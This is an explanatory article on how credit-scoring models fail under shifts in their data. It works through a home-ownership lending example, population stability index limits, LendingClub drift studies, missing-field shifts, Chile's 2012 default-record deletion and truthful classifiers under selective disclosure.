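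Weighting also doesn't correct for concept shift. Suppose the 15 new renters repay at a rate of 0.96, and the lender records only whether applicants own or rent. Every old renter's record gets a weight of 0.55/0.40 = 1.375. Since all 40 records get the same weight, their average repayment rate remains 0.84. The old records contain no one like the new renters, and the lender can't tell from the features that anything is missing.

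#### Values that the training data lack

Reweighting would not help if none of the earlier applicants had lived with their parents, because there would be no records with that answer to reweight. The weight would be 0.25/0, which is undefined.

LendingClub's 2012 data contain gaps of this kind. No application with a credit score below 660 led to a loan. Mansouri found that another 23,097 applications had no usable score, and none of those led to a loan either. If a recession had pushed many good borrowers' scores below 660, the platform would have had no record of how such people repay.

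Home ownership has so few possible values that almost any lender's first records will include both owners and renters. The lender can then lose its data on renters by denying them. If it approves only owners and refits its model on recent loans alone, p_old is zero for renters and the weight on them, 0.55/0, is undefined. A fall in ownership would be harmless to a lender with full data on both groups, but here it means that more applicants are renters, about whom the lender has stopped learning.

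### What the population stability index detects

Lenders commonly look for changes in their applicants with the *population stability index*, or PSI. It sorts applicants into categories and compares the shares in each:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) ln(P_j / q_j),

where q_j is the earlier share of applicants in category j and P_j is the later share. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) calls it the most widely used measure of its kind and gives a rule of thumb from Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

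When owners fall from 60 to 45 in 100, the index is

(0.45 − 0.60) ln(0.45/0.60) + (0.55 − 0.40) ln(0.55/0.40) = 0.091,

which counts as no substantial change. The national fall from 69.2% to 65.5% gives 0.006. Ownership would have to drop from 60 to 35 in 100 before the index passed 0.25. Yet a fall to 45, or even to 56, can be enough to make denying renters a mistake.

The cut-offs are also rough. *A critical review* cites work by Yurdakul and Naranjo showing that the right cut-off depends on the number of records and categories. It also notes that the index becomes infinite if a category appears in only one of the two periods. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated many data sets from a shift with an index of about 0.25, and the calculated index fell below the cut-off in 27.5% of them.

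A more basic limitation is that the index uses only features, not outcomes. It is 0.091 whether the 15 new renters repay at a rate of 0.84 or 0.96. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the LendingClub loans in a test and left their features unchanged. The PSI and the other warning measures did not change, which was certain in advance because none of them used outcomes. A lender therefore can't learn about concept shift by watching its applicants' features.

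### Did the link between features and default move at LendingClub?

Several 2026 studies of how credit models age use LendingClub's loan records from 2007 to 2018, and they agree that borrowers' features changed. In Solozobov's data, the combined PSI for six features, measured against 2008, was 0.51 in 2009 and 1.96 in 2018. Much of this change is unsurprising, since the platform grew from 4,716 loans in 2009 to 376,905 in 2015 and every year was compared with 2008. Tiwari compared 2018 with the whole period from 2007 to 2016 and found much smaller changes, with a PSI of 0.33 for the share of available credit that borrowers were using, 0.15 for interest rates and 0.01 for income. Neither study reports a PSI for home ownership, although Tiwari's model used that feature.

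These changes did little damage to Tiwari's model. It was trained on loans issued up to 2016 and had an AUC of 0.709 on loans from 2017 and 0.711 on loans from 2018.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, tested directly whether the relationship between features and default had changed. They trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The models ranked the 2016 borrowers slightly better than they had ranked those from 2013. Models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs only 0.008 to 0.016 higher on the same test. If the relationship had changed greatly by 2016, retraining should have helped more.

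The predicted probabilities were less reliable. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and predictions missed the actual rate by seven or eight percentage points on average. Shoeibi and colleagues added the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate. This removed 64% to 93% of the error. Most of the change was therefore consistent with all borrowers becoming riskier together, while their order from least to most risky changed little.

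A change of that kind multiplies everyone's odds of default by about 1.6. In the home-ownership example, it would lower the repayment probability from 0.96 to 0.94 for owners and from 0.84 to 0.76 for renters. A model that didn't account for it would overestimate repayment, and defaults on the lender's loans would eventually reveal the error. A change in the opposite direction would make the model underestimate repayment. Renters would then have a 0.90 probability of repaying, and the lender would be wrong to deny them. But if the change affected everyone alike, the lender could discover this without lending to any renters. It would see defaults among owners fall from 4% to 2.5%, apply the same correction to all its scores, and find renters above the threshold.

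The fifteen new renters, however, change the repayment rate among renters. Shoeibi and colleagues checked how small a change in the relationship their test could detect by altering outcomes according to a rule based on two features. The test responded clearly for only one type of model when they changed 9.2% of outcomes, and for none when they changed 4.6% or 1.5%. If the new renters repay at 0.96 instead of 0.84, that changes 1.8 outcomes per 100 applicants. The test would probably have missed a change this small, and Shoeibi and colleagues say they can't rule out subtle changes.

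Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, found a greater benefit from retraining. Their model used ten features, including home ownership. When they trained it just once, on loans made before 2010, its average AUC from 2010 to 2018 was 0.608. When they retrained it every year on the previous three years of loans, the average was 0.661.

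This could mean that the link between features and default changed, or that the first model was weak because it had little data to learn from. By Solozobov's counts, LendingClub had made only about 10,000 loans before 2010, while a model retrained for 2015 could learn from about 410,000. Rahman and Tabassum also tried retraining the model just once in nine years. This raised the average AUC to 0.641, an increase about three-fifths as large as the one from retraining every year. That fits a poor starting model better than a relationship that kept changing, but the study does not separate the two explanations.

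### Young loans and unfinished records

The measured default rate can also rise or fall depending on how long ago the loans were made. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, studied 4.2 million mortgages and other records whose outcomes take years to appear. If a lender counts every loan that has not yet defaulted as a success, recent loans look safer than they are. Models that Yin and colleagues trained on records labeled this way underestimated the default rates of the six most recent years of mortgages by a median of 59% to 66%.

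The correction is to divide the observed default rate by the loans' *maturity*, the share of eventual defaults that have already happened. If 4% of a year's loans will eventually default and half of those defaults have occurred, the lender sees 2% and should divide it by 0.5. In the home-ownership example, a fall in owners' defaults from 4% to 2% was the only hint that good risks had joined the renters, but half-mature loans to owners would produce the same 2%.

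Retraining on recent loans can make the problem worse. Yin and colleagues prove that, given enough data, common methods for choosing how much history to use will choose the youngest group of loans even when nothing has changed. The methods correctly detect that the youngest loans have a different default rate, but that difference is due only to the loans' age.

LendingClub's default rate depends heavily on how one treats unfinished loans. For 2018, Tiwari has 56,311 loans with a default rate of 15.75%, and Solozobov has 63,539 loans with a default rate of 25%. The two rates agree if all 7,228 additional loans in Solozobov's data count as defaults, for example because their payments were overdue when the records ended. So the 2018 default rate was either well below its 2016 level or above it, depending on how one treats those loans. Shoeibi and colleagues also can't tell how much of the rise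 they found between 2013 and 2016 was real, because their data include only loans that had already ended and don't record each loan's length or when the data collection stopped.

### The missing column

All of these drift studies use loans that LendingClub approved. The 2023 simulation showed that a steady AUC among borrowers is weak evidence about applicants. Similarly, a stable link between features and default among borrowers does not show what happened among the applicants LendingClub rejected.

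LendingClub's data include a separate file of rejected applications, but it has no field for home ownership. When Mansouri combined the 2012 files of approved loans and rejected applications, the features in both were the loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, credit score, years of employment, state, part of the postal code and loan purpose. Some of these are not strictly comparable. For example, the rejected file gives the amount requested, but the amount for an approved loan may be lower than the applicant asked for because LendingClub could reduce it.

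Researchers therefore can't use these files to calculate what share of LendingClub's applicants owned homes, whether that share fell, or how often the platform rejected renters. They can calculate the share of owners among borrowers, but that share also depends on approval decisions, so it can be misleading. The lender in the running example approves only owners, so all its borrowers own homes both before and after the share of owners among applicants falls from 60% to 45%. The PSI is zero for its borrowers and 0.091 for its applicants.

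If a lender's application records included home ownership for everyone who applied, the lender could see that more applicants were renting. To find out whether renters had become better risks, it would still need to know how some of them repaid their loans.

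## A data field that disappears

Recorded home ownership can fall sharply even if nobody sells a house. Chien and colleagues mention a lender that stops collecting home ownership data while its model still uses it. They do not say what the lender's software does with the empty field, and the effect on applicants depends almost entirely on that.

### What a blank counts as

Suppose the file in the running example stores 1 for an owner and 0 for a renter, and the software turns an empty field into a 0. Once the lender drops the question, the software treats all 100 applicants as renters. They all score 0.84, below the threshold of 0.85. The lender denies all of them, including the 60 owners, who would repay with probability 0.96.

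The lender could instead remove home ownership from the model and refit it on the original 100 records. The model would then have no way to tell applicants apart, so it would give them all the overall repayment rate,

0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.84 = 0.912,

and the lender would approve everyone.

| What the lender does about the empty field | Score for all 100 applicants | Decision | Expected profit |
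|---|---|---|---|
| Counts blanks as renters | 0.84 | Denies all | $0 |
| Counts blanks as owners | 0.96 | Approves all | $12,400 |
| Drops the field and refits the model | 0.912 | Approves all | $12,400 |

The lender earned $13,200 with the field intact. Losing that information costs it only $800, the expected loss on 40 renters it can no longer identify. But if the lender treats applicants with a blank field as renters, it loses the whole $13,200.

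Counting blanks as owners also gives a wrong score, but the lender would soon find out. It would expect four defaults in 100 loans and get about nine, and the new records would pull the score down toward 0.912. Approving everyone would still have been the right decision. If the lender counts blanks as renters, it makes no loans to them and so gets no new records to correct the score.

### How long the mistake can last

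If nobody intervened, the lender that counts blank answers as renters would deny every applicant from the day the question disappeared, and so would never learn whether any of them would have repaid. But a lender whose approvals drop from 60 in 100 to none would surely look for the cause, and it doesn't need repayment data to notice the drop.

The problem is harder to spot in a scorecard with many features. The gap between 0.84 and 0.96 is 1.52 in log-odds. If owning a home adds that much to an applicant's score, a blank field removes it, and the lender denies every owner whose correct score is between 0.85 and 0.963. Because owners above 0.963 still get loans, a manager might blame the drop in approvals on a weaker economy.

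However, this version of the error partly corrects itself. The approved owners, whom the file lists as renters, repay more often than the model predicts. Refitting the model on their records raises the scores of other applicants with a blank field, although the old records may slow the change.

In the one-feature example, the error is most likely to last if only a few fields go blank. Suppose the lender's phone app leaves out the question about owning or renting, and four of the 60 owners apply through it. Approvals fall from 60 to 56 in 100. The file now lists 44 renters, whose average repayment rate is 37.44/44 = 0.851, so denying them all is now a mistake. But the mistake costs the lender only $80 per 100 applicants, and the population stability index is 0.007, far below the usual warning level of 0.1.

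### Gaps with a flag and gaps without one

Zhou and colleagues proved that missingness shift reduces to covariate shift, but the reduction requires a *flag*, a marker that distinguishes a blank from a true zero.

The running example shows why it works. If a share m of the home-ownership fields go blank at random, then m × 0.912 of all applicants have a blank and would repay, and m × 0.088 have a blank and would default. The repayment rate among applicants with a blank is therefore

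(m × 0.912) / (m × 0.912 + m × 0.088) = 0.912,

whatever the value of m. The same cancellation leaves recorded owners at 0.96 and recorded renters at 0.84. A change in m moves applicants from one group to another but doesn't change any group's repayment rate.

Zhou and colleagues' proof generalizes this cancellation. It also covers gaps that depend on a fact the file always contains, such as whether someone applied through the app, because m then cancels separately for app users and for everyone else. It does not cover renters leaving the field blank more often than owners, which could happen if disclosure were voluntary.

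Without a flag, the file does not distinguish owners whose field is blank from actual renters. The table shows what happens as more fields go blank at random. A blank makes no difference for a renter, whose field was already 0.

| Share of fields that go blank | Recorded owners | Recorded renters | True repayment rate of recorded renters | Profit forgone by denying them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 0.840 | None |
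| 10% | 54 | 46 | 0.856 | $520 |
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 0.891 | $5,800 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0.912 | $12,400 |

A model trained on the complete file scores recorded renters at 0.84 in every row. Only the first row makes that score correct.

When a lender counts blanks as renters, a fall in missing entries can cause wrong approvals, just as a rise can cause wrong denials. A lender might train its model on a file in which half the fields are blank. Recorded renters in that file repay at a rate of 0.891, so the lender approves everyone. If a new form then records every applicant's answer, the people listed as renters are all actual renters, who repay at a rate of 0.84. The lender loses an average of $20 on each of them until enough defaults correct its estimate.

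Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for linear models, random gaps in the training data have the same effect as a penalty on large coefficients. This is because the gaps shrink the apparent difference between owners and renters. In the table, it falls from 0.12 to 0.07 when half the fields are blank, because many of the people counted as renters are owners.

### A formula that does worse than guessing

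When a model has several features, a disappearing field can do more damage than its own coefficient would suggest. Zhou and colleagues show this with two features, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y:

X₂ = aX₁ + noise
Y = bX₁ + cX₂ + noise.

X₁ and both noise terms are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The old data are complete, but in the new data X₁ is always missing and recorded as 0.

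For example, let X₁ be an applicant's home equity, X₂ their cash savings, and Y a measure of how well they repay, all relative to the average. Set a = −3, b = 3 and c = 1. Home equity and savings both help people repay, but people with more equity tend to have much less cash because they have put their money into the house.

If an applicant's equity is one unit above average and their savings are three units below average, the correct prediction is 3 × 1 + (−3) = 0, which means average repayment. When the equity field goes blank, the old formula treats the applicant's equity as average and gives 3 × 0 + (−3) = −3, a prediction of very poor repayment.

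The actual outcome is the sum of the two noise terms, so it has a variance of 2, and a lender that guessed the average for everyone would have an average squared error of 2. The old formula misses by 3X₁ plus noise, so its error is 9 + 1 = 10. A model refitted to use savings alone would give savings a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 1, and its error would be 1.9, because savings predict little about repayment when the lender can't see the equity that offsets them.

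With a = −b/c, the old formula's error divided by that of guessing is

(b² + 1) / (c² + 1),

which is 5 in this case and about 50 if b is 10. By choosing a large enough b, Zhou and colleagues can make the old formula as bad as they like compared with guessing.

The 0 in the blank field is also the feature's average, so a lender that replaced missing values with the average would make the same error. That approach would have worked well in the one-feature example, where the model adds 0.12 for owners to a base of 0.84. An average ownership value of 0.6 gives 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.912, the correct score. Using the average fails here because the missing fact is related to another feature the model still uses.

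### Correcting for gaps the lender can't see

A lender that doesn't flag blank fields does not know how many there are. Its file would list a quarter of applicants as homeowners if a quarter owned homes and no fields were blank, but also if half owned homes and half of those owners had blank fields.

Zhou and colleagues show that the lender can correct its model without knowing which applicants recorded as 0 are actually owners. A recorded 1 always belongs to an actual owner, so the lender can compare the share of 1s in the old and new files. If the share falls from 60% to 45%, the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so a quarter of the owners who used to be recorded as owners no longer are.

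The lender then takes its old records, whose outcomes it knows, changes a random quarter of the 1s to 0s, and refits the model. On average, this moves 15 owners into the group listed as renters and raises that group's repayment rate to 0.873, the same as when 15 would-be buyers rented but repaid like owners. This rate is the correct score for new applicants listed as renters, and the lender has found it without making new loans.

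The method assumes that the applicants have not changed. But recorded ownership would also fall from 60 to 45 in 100 if homes became less affordable. If the 15 new renters then repaid at the same rate as other renters, 0.84, the correction would still produce 0.873, and the lender would approve 55 renters and lose $1,100. The applicants' recorded features are identical in both situations, so the lender would need outside evidence to tell which had occurred, such as a change to its application form on the day recorded ownership fell.

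Random blanking also requires the new file to have at least as many gaps as the old one, because the lender can add gaps to its old records but can't remove them. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that works in both directions:

β = M⁻¹[(1 − r) ⊙ v].

Here β is the list of corrected coefficients, and v is the list of average products of each feature with the outcome in the old data. The matrix M gives the average products of the features with one another in the new data. For each feature, 1 − r is the ratio of the new share of nonzero values to the old share, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The paper's printed formula has r where its derivation gives 1 − r.

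In the example of equity and savings, the equity column is now empty, leaving only savings. The ratio for savings is 1, the average product of savings and repayment in the old data is 1, and the average of savings squared is 10. The corrected coefficient is therefore 1/10 = 0.1, the same as the lender would get by refitting the model using new outcomes.

Zhou and colleagues tested the formula in two simulations. One feature was missing 90% of the time in the old data and 10% in the new data, and the other had the reverse pattern. They measured errors as a share of the outcome's variance, so guessing the average gives an error of 1. Uncorrected linear models had errors of 1.26 and 1.10. Corrected models had errors of 0.19 and 0.21, almost as low as models trained on new outcomes. A more flexible model built from many decision trees did as well as possible in one simulation without any correction,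 because both features carried the same information and it could use whichever was present.

The correction did not help with real data. Zhou and colleagues trained linear models at one hospital to predict which critical-care patients would die within 48 hours, then applied them at another hospital. In one direction, the AUC fell from 0.593 without correction to 0.555 and 0.540 with the two correction methods. Corrected models also did worse in the other direction. The hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their record-keeping, which would violate the method's main assumption. A lender that has just changed its form is a better candidate for the correction because its applicants before and after the change are probably similar, but Zhou and colleagues had no data from such a lender.

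### When the training data have no blanks

Adding a flag does not help if the old records are complete. The flag would be 0 in all 100 records of the running example, so every coefficient on it would fit the data equally well. A procedure that penalizes large coefficients would set this one to zero. A new applicant with a blank field would then score 0.84, because home ownership would be recorded as 0 and the flag would add nothing. If the file had stored 1 for renters and 0 for owners, the same applicant would score 0.96, so an arbitrary coding choice would decide whether everyone or no one got a loan.

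The change still counts as covariate shift, but importance weighting can't help, because no old record has a blank to reweight.

The lender can create the examples it lacks by copying its old records and deleting the home-ownership entry from each copy. A separate model fitted to these copies gives the correct score of 0.912 if the new gaps arise at random. Statisticians call a model for one pattern of gaps a *pattern submodel*.

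Old blanks can also mislead if they had a different cause from the new ones. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish predictions that use only the recorded values from predictions that also use the fact that a value is missing. In their example, a hospital predicts brain injury partly from whether a patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so a blank is a warning sign. If the hospital later got the answer from a pharmacy database and the connection failed, the blank would have nothing to do with brain injury, but a model trained on the old blanks would still raise the predicted risk.

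The same could happen to a lender. If only renters used to leave the home-ownership field blank, a model with a flag would correctly learn to score blanks at 0.84. If the lender then dropped the question, the model would deny everyone, even though the flag worked and the old data contained blanks.

*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) proposes models that rely less on features that are often missing, but notes that they too may perform worse when the pattern of missing values changes. The method would not reduce a model's reliance on a field that was always complete in the training data. *MIRRAMS* (2025) trains models on simulated missing values to prepare them for patterns absent from the training data, and warns that a poor choice of simulation can harm performance.

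A lender can also test for the problem before changing its application form. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends training a model on data collected under one policy and testing it on data collected under another. In the home-ownership example, the lender would blank the field in its old records, run the model and see approvals fall from 60 to zero. This test needs no new applicants, but it works only for changes the lender can foresee.

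### Chile's deletion of default records

In February 2012, Chile's congress passed a law requiring credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts, to stop reporting some people's defaults to lenders. The law applied to anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000, as of December 2011. It covered 2.8 million people, 21% of Chilean adults. According to press reports, its purpose was to help people whom the 2010 earthquake had pushed into financial trouble.

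*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) studied what happened to borrowing after the deletion. The deleted entries left no flag, so the bureaus' files no longer distinguished people with deleted defaults from people with no defaults. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through the banking regulator, but they could no longer see smaller defaults owed to department stores and other non-bank creditors. The law did not affect new defaults, which bureaus reported as usual.

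#### Measuring the change in predictions

Liberman and colleagues had monthly records on every bank borrower in Chile but could not see the banks' credit models, so they built substitutes using *random forests*, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest had 150 trees and predicted whether a borrower would add to their bank defaults in the next six months. One forest used past borrowing, current balances, available credit, gender and the bureau's default records, and the other used the same information without the default records.

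The difference between the two predictions shows how much the deletion should have changed a well-informed bank's view of each person. For borrowers with no defaults on file, predicted default risk rose in 89% of cases, by an average of 29%. For borrowers with defaults, it fell in 95% of cases, by an average of 32%. Overall accuracy barely changed. On borrowers outside the training data, the log likelihood (a measure of fit, where closer to zero is better) went from −0.295 to −0.305. A bank that watched only overall accuracy might have thought it had lost very little, even though its predictions for many individuals had changed a lot.

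#### What happened to borrowing

In the six months after the deletion, new borrowing by people with a default on file rose 46% relative to those without one. This simplest comparison combines a gain for one group with a possible loss for the other, so it does not show whether total lending rose or fell.

Liberman and colleagues therefore grouped borrowers by how much the deletion changed their predicted risk. They used people whose predicted risk changed by less than 15% as a comparison group and measured how everyone else's borrowing changed relative to that group's.

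| Change in predicted default | Share of observations | Average change in prediction | Effect on new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 15% | 53% | Up 22% | Down 6.4% |
| Fell by at least 15% | 16% | Down 29% | Up 11.8% |
| Moved by less than 15% | 32% | | Comparison group |

Borrowing across the two affected groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The gains were larger per person, but more people were in the group that lost.

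These estimates depend on the assumption that the deletion did not affect the comparison group. Liberman and colleagues checked this among people in that group with defaults near the 2.5 million peso limit. Those just below it, whose records were deleted, borrowed about as much as those just above it, whose records stayed. Before the law, borrowing had also moved in parallel in all three groups.

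The losses fell heavily on poorer people with clean records. About a quarter of the borrowers whose predicted risk rose the most came from high-income backgrounds, compared with more than 60% of those whose risk rose only slightly. Without the default records, a bank had trouble telling poorer people who had never defaulted from the people the law was supposed to help, because the two groups resembled each other. Liberman and colleagues also simulated a ban on using gender and found that it would raise predicted default disproportionately for women.

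The study followed borrowing for only the first six months after the deletion, through July 2012, so it can't show whether people who lost access to credit later regained it. The missing information did start to come back as many people defaulted on new debts. Three years after the deletion, the number of people with a reported default had almost returned to its earlier level. The study also measured loans, not applications, so the fall in borrowing could include refusals, smaller loans and people who decided not to borrow.

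### Coarser predictions and misread blanks

Chile's banks seem to have understood what the deletion of defaults had done and adjusted to it. Borrowing fell among people whose predicted risk should have risen, almost none of whom had bank defaults. If banks had kept their old formulas and treated a deleted default as no default, people with clean records would have kept the same scores, and only people with deleted defaults would have gained. The median interest rate on small loans also rose, from 26% to about 31% soon after the deletion and to nearly 35% by the fourth quarter, while the rate on large loans did not change.

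If so, people with clean records lost out because banks had less information, and no bank needed to make a mistake. The predictions became coarser, in the sense that they were correct for a larger and more mixed group. That can still lead to denials. In the home-ownership example, dropping the field happened to help the renters, because the average of 0.912 was above the threshold. If renters repaid at a rate of 0.65 instead of 0.84, the average would be

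0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.836,

and a lender without the field would deny all 100 applicants. Sixty of them would be qualified on the basis of home ownership, but the lender's score would be exactly right for the applicants as a whole.

Test loans would distinguish the two problems. A lender that mistook blanks for renters would expect 84% of a random group of applicants to repay and would find that 91% did. It could then correct the score and approve everyone. The lender with the average of 0.836 would expect about 84% to repay, and about 84% would. More repayment data of the same kind would never help the owners, who would need the lender to start asking about home ownership again or find another feature that identified them.

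When a data field disappears, how much information a lender loses depends on what its other fields already reveal. In April 2023, the three main US credit bureaus finished deleting unpaid medical bills of less than $500 from people's credit reports. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compared people whose medical debts had been just below $500 with people whose debts had been just above it. The deletion cut the number of medical debts on a typical affected report by 61% but had no detectable effect on credit scores, credit limits or repayment over the next two years. The estimates rule out an average rise in credit scores of more than about five and a half points in the first year.

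Duarte and colleagues then trained pairs of credit models, one with medical debt and one without, much as Liberman and colleagues had done with default records in Chile. The two versions performed almost identically. Medical debt alone predicted default, but it added almost nothing once a model included the rest of a person's credit history. It could still change the predictions for low-income people with short histories, because the model had little other data about them and gave weight to what was mostly noise.

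## Home ownership disclosed only by choice

In Chien and colleagues' subgroup example, a lender stops requiring applicants to say whether they own a home, and some owners choose not to mention it. Most owners still disclose it and still get loans, so the lender's business changes little. Chien and colleagues' simulated subgroup shift did not include the choice to withhold home ownership.

### Ten silent owners

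Suppose that ten of the 60 owners in the running example leave the question blank. The 40 renters leave it blank too, since saying that they rent would not help them. The software counts a blank as renting, so all 50 silent applicants score 0.84 and the lender denies them. As a group they would repay at a rate of

(40 × 0.84 + 10 × 0.96) / 50 = 43.2 / 50 = 0.864,

which is above the threshold of 0.85. Lending to all 50 would earn $1,400, because the lender would make $2,200 on the ten owners and lose $800 on the renters. Flagging the blanks would not separate owners from renters, because both left the question blank.

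The lender can't see this mistake in its loan records. The 50 owners who answered still repay at a rate of 0.96, so defaults stay at 4%, and the applicants who didn't answer get no loans. The application records change only slightly. Approvals fall from 60 to 50 per 100 applicants, and the population stability index is 0.04, well below the usual warning level of 0.1. The problem was much easier to notice when the whole field disappeared, because approvals fell from 60 to zero.

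Smaller groups are easier to overlook. If a group makes up a share s of applicants, and the lender used to approve a share a of the group, then denying the whole group lowers the overall approval rate by s × a. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants and had a 60% approval rate, the drop is 1.2 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants a month, a lender's approval rate would vary by about 1.5 points from month to month by chance alone.

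In one of Chien and colleagues' main experiments, the lender approved nobody in the subgroup, whereas a system without censoring approved 33.7%. The overall approval rate was 28.3% instead of 33.9%, a much less noticeable drop. Even a table of approval rates by group would not reveal the owners who didn't disclose their ownership if nothing else in their files distinguished them from renters.

### Why good risks might speak up

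Economists have a reason to doubt that the ten owners would stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that people with good news will disclose it if others treat silence as a bad sign.

Suppose a lender sets interest rates according to risk, and its applicants fall into four equal groups with repayment probabilities of 0.98, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.86. Each applicant can prove which group they belong to at no cost. If everyone stays silent, the lender charges them all a rate based on the average, 0.92. The top two groups can get a better rate by disclosing, so they do. The average among those still silent drops to 0.88, and now the 0.90 group gains by disclosing. Only the riskiest group is left, so the lender can infer that anyone who stays silent belongs to it. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

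The incentive is even stronger in the running example because the lender only approves or denies. It treats every silent applicant as a renter, so owners are denied unless they disclose. If all 60 owners understood this and could prove that they owned their homes, only the 40 renters would stay silent. The lender's assumption would then be true, and the renters' score of 0.84 would be exactly right.

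But the opposite assumption could also be self-fulfilling. If the lender approved silent applicants, owners would not need to disclose. All 100 applicants could stay silent, and as a group they would repay at a rate of 0.912, so the lender would be right to approve them. Whether renters get loans can therefore depend on what the lender first assumes about silent applicants. A lender whose software treats a blank answer as renting has made the harsher assumption, perhaps without anyone considering it.

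### Why some owners stay silent anyway

Unravelling happens only if owners know that disclosure helps them, can prove that they own a home, and find it worth the trouble. In the running example, four silent owners out of 60 are enough to make the lender's policy a mistake, just as four blank fields were. If renters repaid at a rate of 0.75, it would take 37 silent owners.

Some people value their privacy more than a better chance of a loan. Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* examines 2.3 million applications to Auxmoney, a German online lender that lets applicants choose whether to share their bank transactions. With other characteristics held constant, women were 5% less likely to share than men, and 48-year-olds were 25% less likely than 38-year-olds. Nam notes that this fits earlier research in which women and older people were more concerned about privacy.

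Disclosure can also cost money or time. GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must Have Amenity for Credit Conscious Renters* (2025) describes companies that report rent payments to credit bureaus, typically at a cost to the tenant. An owner who wants a small loan, or who can borrow elsewhere at a slightly higher rate, may not bother to look for the deed to the house. (The lender's own cost of checking a claim is a separate obstacle.)

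Other applicants don't know that disclosure would help. They can't tell from an optional question that the software will treat a blank as "rents". CRE Daily's *Rent Reporting Helps Renters Build Credit Faster* lists lack of awareness, along with fees, as a reason few renters use reporting services. But information alone may not be enough to get applicants to disclose. Auxmoney shows every applicant a message about the average discount for sharing bank data, and only 8% of the applicants in Nam's data shared theirs. The lender also warns that sharing can lead to a rejection or a higher interest rate, so some applicants may have had good reason to decline.

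Finally, some owners can't prove that they own their home. For example, an inherited house might still be registered in a dead parent's name. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models a related problem. In the model, people with little data disclose all of it, but they still suffer because the person judging them suspects they are hiding something. People with a lot of data benefit because they can leave out the unfavorable parts.

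### Models that never reward hiding a fact

Lenders that make questions optional usually worry that applicants will do the opposite and hide facts that would count against them. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents models that give applicants no reason to hide such facts.

They write x → x′ if an applicant with features x can report x′ by leaving some features out. A model f gives each report a 1 for approval or a 0 for denial. The model is *truthful* if

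f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x → x′.

In other words, leaving out information never turns a denial into an approval. The main example is a college that considers two admissions tests. An applicant who reports only a high score on the second test may look promising. But if the college accepts that applicant, it must also accept applicants with a low score on the first test and a high score on the second, because they could leave out the low score.

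Under this definition, a truthful model cannot approve applicants who leave the home ownership question blank while denying those who say they rent, because renters would then leave it blank too. The lender in the running example denies both groups, so its model is truthful, but it is still wrong about the applicants who leave the question blank. A truthful model removes the incentive to hide unfavorable facts, but it can still wrongly deny applicants who don't mention favorable ones.

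Krishnaswamy and colleagues also point out that withholding is a problem only if the training data have gaps that arose for innocent reasons. If every past record is complete, the lender can reject anyone who withholds anything and so force everyone to disclose. This policy works if everyone can disclose, but it shuts out the ten silent owners if they can't prove that they own their homes.

Sometimes this is the best a lender can do. In the running example, the two sensible truthful policies are approving everyone, which earns $12,400, and approving only the 50 owners who disclose, which earns $11,000. But if renters repaid at a rate of 0.75, approving everyone would earn only $5,200, and the lender would do better to deny all silent applicants, including the ten owners among them.

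#### Three ways to build a truthful model

The first method, MINCUT, considers every combination of answers in the training data, with a blank as one possible answer. Approving a combination counts as one error for each past applicant with those answers who turned out badly, and denying it counts as one error for each who turned out well. The method then finds the set of approvals with the fewest errors, subject to the rule that if it denies a combination, it must also deny every combination that an applicant could reach from it by leaving answers out. This is a version of a standard computer science problem, splitting a network in two by removing the connections with the smallest total weight. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that the result is optimal if the lender knows the true distribution of applicants. With many features, though, most combinations appear only once or not at all, so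 the method has little data for judging them.

HILL-CLIMBING uses a collection of simpler models, each of which uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who has left one of them blank. The lender approves an applicant if any of the models does, so disclosing another fact cannot lower the applicant's chances. To train the models, HILL-CLIMBING refits each in turn on the past applicants whom all the others reject, and stops when the total number of errors no longer falls. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful model is equivalent to some collection of this kind.

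The third method modifies logistic regression. It codes every feature as zero or a positive number, records a blank as zero, and does not allow negative coefficients, so leaving out a fact cannot raise the score. Facts that count against an applicant need recoding. For instance, a lender could replace the amount of debt with how far it falls below some maximum, so that reporting a small debt raises the score. The lender could also divide debt into ranges and give each range its own yes-or-no feature, which worked better in practice.

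#### How accurate they are

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit data from four countries. They used equal numbers of good and bad cases, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They also deleted 20% of the entries at random to create gaps that didn't reflect applicants' choices. The table shows accuracy when the models could use all the features and the researchers had divided numerical features into ranges.

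| Model | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINCUT | 53.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| HILL-CLIMBING, with four selected features | 79.4% | 63.2% | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| Truthful logistic regression | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
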